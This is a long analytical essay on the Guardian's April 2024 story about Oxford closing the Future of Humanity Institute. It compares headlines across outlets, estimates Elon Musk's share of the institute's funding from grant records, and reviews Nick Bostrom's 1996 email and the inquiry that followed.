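# The Guardian's April 2024 report on Oxford closing the Future of Humanity Institute

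## The institute, its closure and the Guardian's report

The Guardian, a British newspaper, published Nick Robins-Early's news story "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher" on 19 April 2024. The story was about the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The philosopher in the headline is Nick Bostrom, a Swede who founded FHI in 2005 and directed it until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. The journalist Tom Ough, who wrote a history of the institute, later complained that the newspaper had played up one donation from Musk and retold old scandals. The account below of the article's contents is based on its headline, byline and date and on other writers' descriptions of it.

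### The institute

Bostrom arrived at Oxford in 2003 as a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy, which later housed FHI. The money for an institute came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote books about the future of technology. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a small part of it was enough to employ a few people for three years.

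FHI outlived that first term by sixteen years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's final report, is the fullest record of those years. Anders Sandberg, who was one of Bostrom's first recruits and stayed to the end, warns that the report is neither unbiased nor complete. In the early years, he writes, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director. They spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, the use of technology to improve human abilities, partly because an EU grant paid for it. They also worked on disasters. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, essays on threats such as asteroid impacts and nuclear war, and FHI held a conference on the same subject.

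A year later Bostrom began a book of his own about risks to humanity. The chapter on artificial intelligence grew until it replaced the rest, and it was published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. Bostrom warned in it that building machines far more intelligent than people would probably be humanity's last decisive act, whether it went well or badly. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the book as a New York Times bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk, the entrepreneur behind Tesla and SpaceX, praised it publicly.

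FHI's income rose sharply after the book. Sandberg records a €2 million award from the European Research Council and, in 2015, grants from the Future of Life Institute, a separate non-profit that was distributing Musk's money. The largest sums came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, which gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 gift was the largest the Faculty of Philosophy had received. In these years FHI set up teams on biological risks and on AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions that might steer the development of AI, and opened a two-year programme for young researchers. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors.

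Much of the argument over FHI is about ideas that its members helped to develop. Sandberg defines an existential risk as a way humanity could die out prematurely or lose its long-term potential. This includes disasters that people would survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovered.

Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes effective altruism (EA) as a movement whose members try to quantify and maximise altruistic efforts. Toby Ord, a senior philosopher at FHI, helped found the movement, which first focused on poverty in the developing world. People who join Ord's charity, Giving What We Can, pledge a tenth of their earnings to charities they judge effective.

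Longtermism is the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Bostrom gave one argument for it in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He argued that the future could contain so much happiness that even a delay in reaching it would be an enormous loss. A catastrophe that eliminated that future would be far worse, so longtermists put great weight on reducing existential risk. Many effective altruists adopted this view over the 2010s, and the movement's money and talent moved towards the subjects that FHI had been studying.

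FHI was a university unit with a director and a payroll, while EA is a loose movement with its own charities and donors. The two shared people and ideas, and in 2021 FHI moved into Trajan House, a building on the outskirts of Oxford that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

### From the freeze to the closure

Because FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, the Faculty controlled its hiring and fundraising. The main dates of its last years come from the closing statement that the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) put on its website and from Ough's chapter:

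- 2020: the Faculty freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising.
- Late 2022: FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapses.
- January 2023: Bostrom publishes an apology for a racist email that he wrote in 1996.
- August 2023: Oxford ends its investigation of Bostrom, who returns to his duties.
- Late 2023: the Faculty decides not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.
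- 16 April 2024: FHI closes.

The freeze came about two years before FTX failed and before the email became public, so neither affair can have caused it. The freeze had done much of its damage by then. The AI governance team, FHI's largest, left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation. Sandberg writes that a large part of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million stayed unspent because the Faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later stopped them. Ough reports that negotiation occasionally eased the hiring freeze for short periods, but that by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

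FTX's collapse affected FHI through EA. In the summer of 2022, Bankman-Fried and his allies were planning to give large sums to longtermist causes. Much of the planning took place in the Bahamas, and FHI staff were among those who travelled between there and Oxford. Ough writes that when the exchange failed, the fraud damaged the reputation of everyone associated with it. Bostrom was then suspended during the inquiry into his 1996 email, which left the institute without its director for months.

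Some staff learned of the closure by accident. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, was at his desk in March 2024 when a university IT worker told him that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. Bostrom has since founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, where he is principal researcher.

### The Guardian's story

The Guardian reported in a nine-word headline that Oxford had closed an institute run by a philosopher with Musk's backing. The headline didn't name the institute or Bostrom.

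The Oxford Times, the city's local newspaper, quoted a statement that Bostrom had made to the Guardian. Bostrom said the institute had begun to face "a pressure to conform", and he spoke of "a death by bureaucracy". He added that FHI was administratively part of the Faculty of Philosophy, although most of its researchers were by then not philosophers. The Guardian therefore had Bostrom's own explanation of the closure, which was a quarrel with the Faculty.

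There are two sources for the controversies, with opposing sympathies. One is Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity*, a post from the Center for Genetics and Society, which has criticised Bostrom since at least 2006 for his support of genetic enhancement. The writer recommends "the Guardian obituary" as a useful supplement to Oxford's brief announcement because it "digs up some of the dirt surrounding FHI and its key personnel". The post does not identify the article further, but it places the closure "last week", which fits the Guardian's 19 April story better than the long feature that its sister paper, the Observer, ran on 28 April. The word "obituary" also suggests that the article covered the institute's history as well as its closure.

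Ough, the other witness, liked the story much less. Surveying the tributes and obituaries that followed the closure, he wrote that the Guardian was "making the most of Musk's single donation to FHI". He said the paper had taken the opportunity "to invoke its favourite folk devil" and had retold the stories of EA's various scandals. In the sociology of the press, a folk devil is someone the media portray as a threat to society, and Ough plainly means Musk.

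A critic and an admirer of FHI both found the scandals conspicuous in the Guardian's story, which is fair evidence that it covered the scandals at some length. It is weaker evidence of their share of the coverage, since neither writer reports how much of the article dealt with scandal and how much with the dispute at Oxford.

Ough objects to how much the paper makes of one gift, and he treats its return to EA's scandals as part of the same habit, but he does not accuse it of getting a fact wrong. His own chapter describes both FTX and the email in some detail, so he cannot think that a history of FHI should leave the scandals out. They appear about twenty pages in, after the institute's growth, the freeze and the quarrels over hiring, and the reader sees them as late setbacks for an institute that was already failing. A news report has no room for that much background, so its writer has to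 choose a few facts to represent the rest.

Ough is not a neutral judge of that decision. He visited FHI in the mid-2010s as a self-described "breathless young newspaper reporter", and he calls Bostrom a visionary. Bostrom hosts the chapter on his website. But Ough also prints complaints from former staff that Bostrom managed the institute badly and that FHI was needlessly uncooperative with the university, which a partisan would have had reason to leave out. His remark about the Guardian is a single sentence with no comparison to other papers, so it is better treated as a claim to check than as a finding.

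### What a frame is

Scholars of the press would say Ough's complaint is about framing. The best-known definition of framing comes from a 1993 paper by Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication, cited here in its Danish translation, *Framing* (Entman, 2015). According to The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, the original is the most widely cited article the Journal of Communication has published.

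To frame something, in Entman's sense, is to choose some aspects of it and make them more salient in a text, in a way that encourages a particular understanding of it. "Salient" here means easier to notice, more meaningful and easier to remember. Entman lists four functions that a frame can perform, and illustrates them from the way American news organisations covered foreign affairs during the Cold War:

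- Defining a problem: journalists picked out certain events abroad, such as civil wars, as problems.
- Naming a cause: they traced the wars to communist rebels.
- Judging: they presented the rebels' conduct as atheistic aggression.
- Suggesting a remedy: they pointed towards American support for the other side.

One sentence can perform several of these functions, and many sentences may perform none. A frame need not include all four.

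To show how much selection can do, Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes against it. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72 per cent. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same choice in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Although both descriptions were accurate, the preference reversed, and only 22 per cent chose the first programme.

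A writer could frame the closure of FHI in at least two ways using only true statements. In one frame, the problem is a university's tie to a disreputable group, scandal caused the closure, Bostrom and his circle are to blame, and the closure is itself the remedy. The Biopolitical Times post, which calls the end of FHI good news for the future of humanity, is close to this frame. In the other, the problem is the loss of a productive institute, the Faculty's rules caused the closure, Oxford is to blame, and the remedy would be to give such groups more freedom or a home outside the university. FHI's closing statement, which complains of "increasing administrative headwinds", fits this second frame.

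Taken alone, the Guardian's headline completes neither frame, because it gives no cause and no remedy. It does contain the label "Elon Musk-backed", and Entman's account of salience explains why a label in that position matters a good deal. Writers can make information salient by placing it prominently, repeating it, or tying it to a symbol the audience already knows. A headline is the most prominent place in a news story, and few names were more familiar in 2024 than Musk's. It is harder to establish whether the label also worked as a judgement. A reader who admired Musk might have taken it as a recommendation, and Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced the audience.

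Bostrom's remark about bureaucracy does not settle the matter in the paper's favour either. Entman argued that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, because a few scattered facts on the other side do not amount to a rival interpretation. A story about scandal could quote Bostrom without changing what most readers took from it. Entman also held that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Comparing the Guardian's headline with other editors' headlines for the same event is one way to see what it left out.

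## Evidence from headlines: how different outlets presented the closure

404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* came out on 17 April 2024, the day after FHI closed and two days before the Guardian's story. Other outlets were still writing about the institute in May. Their editors all had to describe the same event in about a dozen words, so comparing the headlines can show what was unusual about the Guardian's.

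404 Media, a technology news site, identified FHI by its subject. The Decoder, a site that covers AI, began its headline with the founder, *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, and continued "but his institute couldn't survive academia". Adam (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute shuts*, a news item for the journal Nature, gave the institute's full name and asked what would come next for "deep future" research. Cherwell, the university's student newspaper, put a critic's accusation first in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. The Oxford Times opened its report by saying that the university had closed an institute "which previously received funding from Elon Musk". The table uses that opening sentence for the Oxford Times and the headline for every other outlet.

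| Outlet | People and bodies named | Who acts | Description of the institute | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Musk, Oxford | Oxford | "institute" | None |
| 404 Media | None besides the institute | The institute, which "shuts down" | A pioneer of research on AI and existential risk | None |
| The Decoder | Bostrom | The institute, which "couldn't survive" | "his institute" | Academia |
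| The Oxford Times | Musk, Oxford University | Oxford University | "an academic institute" | None |
| Cherwell | Oxford University | Oxford University | "Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids'" | Disrepute, by implication |
| Adam in Nature | None besides the institute | The institute, which "shuts" | Its full name | None |

Only two of the six headlines name Musk, and those two may not be independent. The Oxford Times quoted the statement Bostrom had given to the Guardian, so its reporter could have taken the emphasis on Musk from the Guardian too. 404 Media, which published before the Guardian, first mentioned Musk in its third paragraph, in a list of funders that also included the European Research Council. This gives some support to Ough's view that the Guardian made too much of Musk's money.

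Leaving out the cause is much less unusual. Four of the six headlines give no reason for the closure, and neither does *Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*, from the bioethics site BioEdge. Six headlines are a small sample, but they suggest that this omission was common.

### The Guardian's headline, phrase by phrase

The Guardian's wording, "Oxford shuts down", presents the university as responsible for the closure. Nature and 404 Media used the same verb without an object, so someone reading their headlines could suppose that FHI had run out of money or that its director had retired. The Guardian's version was closer to what happened, since Oxford confirmed that it had decided to close the institute. The Guardian's headline did not mention the Faculty of Philosophy, but few people outside the university would have understood a reference to a quarrel with a faculty.

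The word "institute" doesn't indicate what FHI studied. 404 Media described the subject in four words, "AI 'Existential Risk' Research". In the Guardian's headline, the only indication is the mention of a philosopher running the institute. Bostrom did run FHI for all of its nineteen years, but this wording makes a research group sound like one man's project. The Decoder's "his institute" has the same drawback.

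The Guardian applied "Elon Musk-backed" to the philosopher, Nick Bostrom, rather than to the institute. The Oxford Times said the funding went to FHI and used "previously" to show that it was in the past. The Guardian's phrase has no tense, so a reader could think Musk was still supporting Bostrom in 2024. Whether "backed" is fair depends on the grant records.

The Weekly Worker, a British communist newspaper, presented Bostrom's funding with more hostility than the Guardian's headline did. It ran Demarty's (2024) essay on the closure, *Death in academia*, with a caption about Bostrom's "many billionaire backers for his hype". The word "hype" disparages Bostrom's work, and the Guardian's headline contains no comparable judgment.

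The label also has a practical defence, which is that the Guardian's general readers all know who Musk is, while many will never have heard of Bostrom. The Decoder could lead with Bostrom because its audience follows AI. The Oxford Times, which also writes for the general public, named Musk in its first sentence and then introduced Bostrom as the man known for the theory that humanity may be living in a simulation.

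Musk's fame explains why an editor would name him, but it doesn't show that the headline needed a famous name. General readers would also have understood "Oxford shuts down institute that studied human extinction", which is a word shorter than the Guardian's headline and describes FHI better.

### What the articles added

The outlets differed much less in the body of their reports. The Oxford Times and Cherwell both quoted Bostrom on the "pressure to conform" and Sandberg on the "gradual suffocation" of FHI by Faculty bureaucracy. 404 Media reproduced the closing statement's passage on administrative headwinds, the freeze and the contracts. Anyone who read one of these articles to the end would have learned that FHI's own people blamed the Faculty.

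Two of the outlets also reported Sandberg's criticism of FHI, which is in none of the headlines. Cherwell quoted the final report's admission that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality". The Decoder added Sandberg's view that FHI could have avoided misunderstandings and won more support by communicating better with the academics around it.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reporters drew on the same few sources: FHI's closing statement, Sandberg's report and Bostrom's remarks to the Guardian. The university told them little. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research. Cherwell received a statement about a "difficult decision". So did Daily Nous, a blog about academic philosophy, according to *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a discussion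 on the forum LessWrong.

FHI had given a reason for the closure but Oxford had not, so a headline citing bureaucracy would have relied on FHI's account. The Decoder came close to this by presenting academia's part in the closure as fact in its headline, although its article attributes the explanation to Sandberg. The Guardian's headline was more careful on this point.

### "Eugenics on steroids"

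Most of Cherwell's article had little to do with its headline. The article gives Bostrom's and Sandberg's explanations in its second paragraph and gets to "eugenics on steroids" in the sixth of eight. The phrase comes from Émile Torres, a philosopher who identified as a longtermist until about 2019 and has since become a fierce critic of the movement.

Torres had used the phrase more than a year earlier, arguing that longtermism "is eugenics on steroids" in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, an essay written shortly after Bostrom's apology of January 2023. Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children, and in California alone it led to the forced sterilisation of some 20,000 people. Torres claimed first that the racist and ableist attitudes of the old eugenicists are common among longtermists, and second that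 putting longtermism into practice would produce much the same society as the eugenicists wanted. The essay argues for the first claim and leaves the second to a sequel.

Part of the evidence is Bostrom's 2002 paper, which listed "dysgenic pressures" among existential risks. Bostrom worried that less intellectually talented people might have more children than more talented people, until the species became less intelligent. Torres also quotes passages that point the other way. Bostrom had written that racism was unacceptable, and a set of answers about transhumanism, mostly Bostrom's work, condemned the coercion of the old eugenics programmes. Torres thinks longtermists' other writings contradict these assurances.

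Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru group transhumanism with several other beliefs popular in Silicon Valley under the acronym TESCREAL. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative.

In the Truthdig essay, Torres used the phrase to describe longtermism, a set of ideas that many people outside FHI also held. Cherwell's headline turned it into an accusation against the institute. The word "accused" makes clear that this was somebody's opinion, but the headline mentions the accusation alongside the closure, so a reader could easily assume that the accusation had led to the closure.

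The phrase also opened the headline of Andrew Anthony's feature for the Observer, "'Eugenics on steroids': the toxic and contested legacy of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute", which the Guardian's website carried on 28 April. Cherwell's story was in print on 10 May, on page 4 of *TT24 Week 3* (2024). The student paper may well have borrowed the phrase from the Observer, but the twelve-day gap does not prove it. Cherwell may have put the story online before the print issue, since the text places the scandal over Bostrom's email "15 months ago", which fits April slightly better than May. Its reporter, Poppy Littler-Jennings, also quoted Torres's words "noxious ideology", and she could have found both phrases in the Truthdig essay.

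The Guardian's headline of 19 April contained no such accusation. People who remember the paper's coverage of the closure as an attack may be thinking of the Observer's feature.

### How readers reacted

Effective altruists who discussed that feature online disagreed about how much harm it would do. The person who posted it on a forum for the movement thought much of it was unfair and expected it to put some readers off EA and longtermism. One commenter dismissed it as a loose string of anecdotes that would persuade nobody. Another was alarmed about its effect on people who had never heard of EA, and hoped someone credible would write a balanced rebuttal. One declined to open the link and guessed that the article would cite Torres or Gebru at length. These few people mostly sympathised with FHI's ideas and were guessing how everyone else would react.

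Biopolitical Times, which had welcomed the Guardian's earlier story, took the opposite side. Its writer called FHI's interests "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies". Oxford had not given a cause for the closure, but the writer suggested it was not "much of a stretch" to think that Bankman-Fried's disgrace had affected the university's attitude. The writer offered no evidence for this, and the freeze came too early for the disgrace to explain it. Ough might have feared this kind of inference from a story that dwelt on scandal, but the Guardian can't take much of the blame, since the writer's organisation had been attacking Bostrom for years.

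### Experiments on headlines

In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), psychologists Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues tested whether readers draw mistaken inferences when a headline stresses an article's secondary point over its main one. They used factual reports and opinion pieces. The factual reports are the closest match to the Guardian's news story, and StatsChat's blog post *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), which quotes the New Yorker's account of the research, gives the results for them.

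Readers had better memory for details that fitted the headline. After reading about two opposing crime trends, for example, they more easily recalled the fall in burglaries that the headline had mentioned. Their inferences stayed sound because the mismatch between the headline and the article was obvious enough that they noticed it and corrected their impressions.

If the same holds for the Guardian's story, its readers would have remembered Musk more easily than the hiring freeze, but would not necessarily have concluded that he had anything to do with the closure. The effect on memory might also have been smaller than in the experiment, since most of the Guardian's headline was about the main event. People who saw only the headline, however, could not use the article to correct a false impression.

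*Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* draws a gloomier lesson from Ecker's work, that a misleading headline keeps affecting readers even when the article corrects it. The paper attributes this largely to the "advance organizer effect", in which material people see before a text shapes how they take it in.

A later experiment, *Combatting rumors around the French election* (2023), compared how well people remembered fact-checking articles when the headline asked whether a rumour was true and when it denied the rumour. The 217 participants answered questions about each article's main idea, visual features and specific details, and headline type made no measurable difference to any of the three. For the main idea, the estimated difference in accuracy was 0.01, with a p-value of 0.763, far above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

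Both kinds of headline in this study were about the article's main subject, so it did not repeat Ecker's test. Together, the two studies suggest that a headline's topic affects memory more than its phrasing does. If so, choosing Musk as a topic would matter more than choosing the word "backed."

*The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2016) describes experiments in which people learned a mistaken cause for a news event and kept relying on it in their reasoning after it was corrected. Most earlier studies of this effect had stated the false cause outright. The Guardian's headline stated no cause, so the finding applies only to readers who had inferred one, and nobody appears to have measured how many did.

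A comparison of headlines also cannot establish why an editor chose one. The Guardian could have put Musk's name in the same nine-word headline out of hostility to him, to attract clicks or to help readers place an obscure philosopher. Editors often write the headlines for their reporters' stories, so the choice may not have been Robins-Early's.

Haggstrom (2024), a Swedish researcher on existential risk, explained the title of a blog post about the closure published on the same day as the Guardian's story. Haggstrom removed "RIP" from the draft title, hoping that FHI's people and ideas would not rest in peace but carry on at other institutes. Without a similar explanation from the Guardian's editors, readers can only guess why they put Musk in the headline.

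## Evidence from documents: Musk's money, the official statements and the 1996 email

"Elon Musk-backed" is a claim about money that can be checked against grant records. They show that Musk paid for research at FHI once, in 2015, through the Future of Life Institute (FLI). He probably contributed about £1 million, or about 5 per cent of the major funding on record for FHI's nineteen years.

### Who paid for FHI

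Sandberg gives the fullest account of the institute's income in the text and footnotes of the final report. The table converts those figures into pounds.

| Funder | Years | Amount on record | In pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2006–2014 | £1.3m, then £1.2m | £2.5m |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | £0.9m |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £760,000 and £225,000 | £1.0m |
| FLI | 2015 | $1.8m | £1.2m |
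| European Research Council | 2014 or later | €2m | £1.6m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | £1.6m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.3m | £13.3m |
| Total | | | £22.1m |

James Martin funded FHI through the Oxford Martin School, which is part of the university. Amlin, a reinsurance company, wanted to know whether insurers were creating a shared risk by all relying on the same imperfect catastrophe models.

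The dollar rate of $1.50 to the pound comes from a University of Oxford press release, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), which gives the value of a $1.5 million FLI award as £1 million. The euro conversion assumes €1.25 to the pound, and a somewhat different rate would hardly change the total. The £225,000 from one private donor may already be included in the £760,000, which would make the total about 1 per cent too high.

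Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, gave or promised £14.9 million, about two-thirds of the total. Based on funding alone, the Guardian had a much better case for calling Bostrom "Dustin Moskovitz-backed" than "Elon Musk-backed".

### How much of the money was Musk's

In January 2015 Musk promised FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI received nearly 300 proposals and chose 37 with the help of a review panel. According to Open Philanthropy, FLI could spend only $6 million of Musk's money on this round. Open Philanthropy, the only other donor, added $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund more of the best proposals. Musk therefore supplied about 83 per cent of the money available.

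If Musk provided the same proportion of the $1.8 million that went to FHI's researchers, his share was $1.5 million, or £1.0 million at the 2015 exchange rate. That is 4.5 per cent of the £22.1 million. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a later total of $6.5 million for the round, which would lower Musk's proportion only to 82 per cent.

The exchange rate makes more difference, because FLI spread its payments over up to three years and the pound fell in that time. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, converted Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant at about $1.23 to the pound. At that rate, Musk's $1.5 million would have been worth £1.2 million.

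FLI did not say which donor's money went to which project. CIO's *Future of Life* (2015), a report from the time, said Open Philanthropy was paying for the largest one, a research centre that FHI would run with Cambridge. Open Philanthropy cannot have paid for all of it, because the centre's $1.5 million was more than Open Philanthropy's whole contribution, and the University credited both donors. If all of Open Philanthropy's money went to the centre, Musk's part of FHI's $1.8 million was $614,000, or about £0.4 million. If none of it did, and Musk paid for all of FHI's awards, his part was £1.2 million.

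Sandberg also seems to have counted as FHI's the whole of a grant that it was to share with Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* names Bostrom as the principal investigator for the $1.5 million centre, and Kumar's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (2016) reports a further $227,212 for Evans, an FHI researcher. The two awards total $1.73 million, nearly all of Sandberg's $1.8 million. But the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) confirms that the two institutes were to receive the centre grant together. The announcements do not give the split. If Cambridge took half, Musk's contribution to FHI drops from £1.0 million to about £0.6 million.

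FHI's total income is also uncertain, mainly because of the 2018 gift. The University of Oxford's press office, in *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute*, described a donation of "up to" £13.3 million, with £6 million up front and the rest dependent on hiring. Counting only the £6 million lowers FHI's income to £14.8 million and raises Musk's share to about 7 per cent. That is probably too strict, since Open Philanthropy recorded $12,250,810 of the gift as committed. Open Philanthropy also lists several smaller grants to FHI, totalling about $5.7 million. If FHI received these on top of the two large gifts, Musk's share falls below 4 per cent.

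The Guardian's emphasis on Musk's funding is easier to justify if Open Philanthropy's two large gifts are left out, because his £1.0 million is then about 14 per cent of the remaining £7.2 million. The grant was substantial for an institute that had operated on much smaller sums, and the University said it would make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI.

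### One grant, counted several ways

News reports of the closure differed on this grant. Cherwell wrote that Musk donated £1 million in 2015. That is the University's figure for the joint centre, so Cherwell attributed Open Philanthropy's part to Musk and counted Cambridge's share as FHI's. The Oxford Times was more careful and said that FHI had received "part of" a £1 million grant. The estimate above also happens to give £1.0 million for Musk's contribution, but it starts from the larger sum of $1.8 million, which includes grants to individual researchers.

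There is no record that Musk also gave money to FHI directly, though 404 Media listed him and FLI as separate funders, which could suggest that he did. In explaining its 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy listed FHI's other funders as FLI, the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and "several individual donors". Sandberg doesn't identify the private donors, so Musk could in principle be among them, but Ough's reference to a "single donation" suggests otherwise.

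Sandberg's own summary errs in the opposite direction, and a journalist who relied on it would have missed Musk's connection to FHI. He divides FHI's funding for 2005–2016 into 60 per cent from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. Those percentages are correct only if FLI's 2015 awards are excluded, and his passage on funding never mentions Musk.

### Oxford's use of Musk's name

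Oxford had itself put Musk in a headline nine years before Ough accused the Guardian of invoking a "folk devil". The University's press release of 1 July 2015 began its title with his name. A second University page, Pickles's *Elon Musk funds Oxford research into machine intelligence*, dropped Cambridge from the title but kept Musk. Directly under the headline of its announcement, FLI called its programme "Elon-Musk-backed", almost exactly the phrase the Guardian used.

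Bostrom also drew attention to Musk's role, telling the press office that many people had been talking about the future of AI, and that "Elon - characteristically - decided to actually do something about it". The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) announced the same money a day later but left Musk out of the title. Still, the institute had publicised Musk's name itself, so it had little reason to object when a newspaper later mentioned him.

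The donor belonged in the 2015 headline, however, because the grant itself was the news. The 2024 story was about a closure, and none of these records connects Musk with it. FLI planned to support the winning teams for up to three years, with most projects starting by September 2015. On that schedule Musk's money would have run out in about 2018, some six years before Oxford closed FHI. "Elon Musk-backed" is therefore misleading, because it suggests he was still backing the institute.

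The Guardian had better grounds for applying the label to Bostrom, who was named on the largest award in the round and whose book Musk had endorsed. But Musk had funded a competition that FHI's researchers then won, which is a looser connection than "backed" suggests.

### What FHI and Oxford said about the closure

The grant records also show that FHI did not close for lack of donors. Open Philanthropy had offered more money than the institute could spend under the hiring freeze.

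FHI's closing statement is consistent with this. In four sentences, FHI named the Faculty three times and did not mention the collapse of FTX, the 1996 email or Bostrom's suspension. It also gave no reason for the Faculty's behaviour. The phrase "administrative headwinds" suggests resistance but does not identify what anyone in the Faculty objected to, such as FHI's size, management or research.

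Neither of the University's two statements gave a reason for the closure. The "difficult decision" statement also praised FHI's contribution and thanked its researchers. The "best structures" statement, which a spokesperson gave to the Oxford Times, presented the closure as the result of one of the University's regular reviews.

The remark about structures comes closer to an explanation, because it implies that Oxford preferred a different arrangement for this kind of work. But it is general enough to apply to almost any research group Oxford wanted to close. The spokesperson did not say what was wrong with the existing arrangement, or propose a replacement beyond expecting researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work.

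Both statements praise FHI, and neither mentions Bostrom or any scandal. This is only slight evidence that scandal played no part in the closure, since a university has good reasons to be polite about a unit it is closing, including the feelings of staff who still work there. The statements also don't support FHI's complaint about bureaucracy.

FHI and Oxford also differ about who made the decision. FHI attributed the end of the contracts to the Faculty, while the University described the closure as its own decision. Both could be right if the Faculty let the contracts run out and the University then closed an institute that would soon have had no staff. The Faculty's minutes, its correspondence with Bostrom and any review it made of FHI would settle the matter. The Faculty has not published its internal reasons for the freeze or for ending the contracts.

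### The email, the apology and the finding

The controversy over Bostrom has a fuller public record. In the mid-1990s, as a student in London, he sometimes posted to the Extropians mailing list, an unmoderated forum about science fiction, future technologies and society. In 1996, during a discussion of offensive communication styles, he wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites". According to Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, he added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and he used a racial slur.

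The Daily Beast reported that Bostrom himself posted the email on his website, with an apology, on 9 January 2023 after hearing that somebody was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called the message disgusting and the slur repulsive. He said the message did not represent his views "then or now", and that he had apologised on the list within 24 hours of sending it.

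He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic healthcare leads to unequal social outcomes and sometimes to differences in cognitive capacity, which he called "a huge moral travesty". He said that whether genes also contribute to such differences between groups was outside his area of expertise, and that he would leave the debate to others. He rejected eugenics as people commonly understand the word, but favoured wide parental choice over genetic screening and some forms of enhancement.

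The University told Cherwell that it and the Faculty were investigating, and that it condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". One student told the paper that the email had "tainted" her experience of Oxford.

Much of the criticism was about Bostrom's apology rather than the email. In the apology, he disowned the email but did not rule out a genetic explanation. One reader on a forum for effective altruists thought the apology read like damage control, and took his refusal to answer the question about genes as a sign that he might still hold something like his old opinion. Another, a Nigerian living in Britain, thought slightly better of him for not professing more acceptable views than he held.

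A forum contributor made a more practical argument in *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*. Whatever Bostrom believed, the contributor wrote, his apology had complicated FHI's relations with the University, staff, funders and collaborators, and would make the institute even harder for him to lead. The contributor also said the Faculty was "already concerned" before the University began its investigation.

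Bostrom did not resign. Oxford suspended him during the inquiry, according to Ough, although the University said in its January statement only that an investigation was under way. The inquiry ended on 10 August 2023, seven months after the apology. Bostrom has posted part of the outcome beneath the apology on his website. In it, the investigators told him that "we do not consider you to be a racist", that they did not think he held racist views, and that they considered his apology sincere.

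Bostrom chose the excerpt, and it contains an ellipsis, so the full letter may have included remarks less favourable to him. But the central finding is unambiguous, and misquoting his own employer on such a subject would have been reckless. The finding is compatible with the University's January statement, which condemned the opinions in the email, because the August letter was about what Bostrom believes now. The published part does not mention FHI or say whether he had broken any rule.

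News reports that recalled the email in 2024 should also have included the outcome of the inquiry. Cherwell's story on the closure mentioned the email, the apology and a "backlash" against the institute, but left out that Oxford had decided eight months before the closure that Bostrom was not a racist.

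## Evidence from testimony: why Oxford closed the institute

Most accounts of why FHI closed come from people who worked there, who blame the Faculty's bureaucracy and Bostrom's management in varying proportions. Others have suggested that Oxford thought poorly of the research or wanted to be rid of a scandal.

The Faculty's side is almost entirely missing from the testimony. Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, which includes his chapter on FHI, that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became the Faculty's chair in 2018, according to several former staff. Timpson declined to comment, and the University replied to Ough's detailed questions with its existing statement about research structures.

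### Bureaucracy and a clash of cultures

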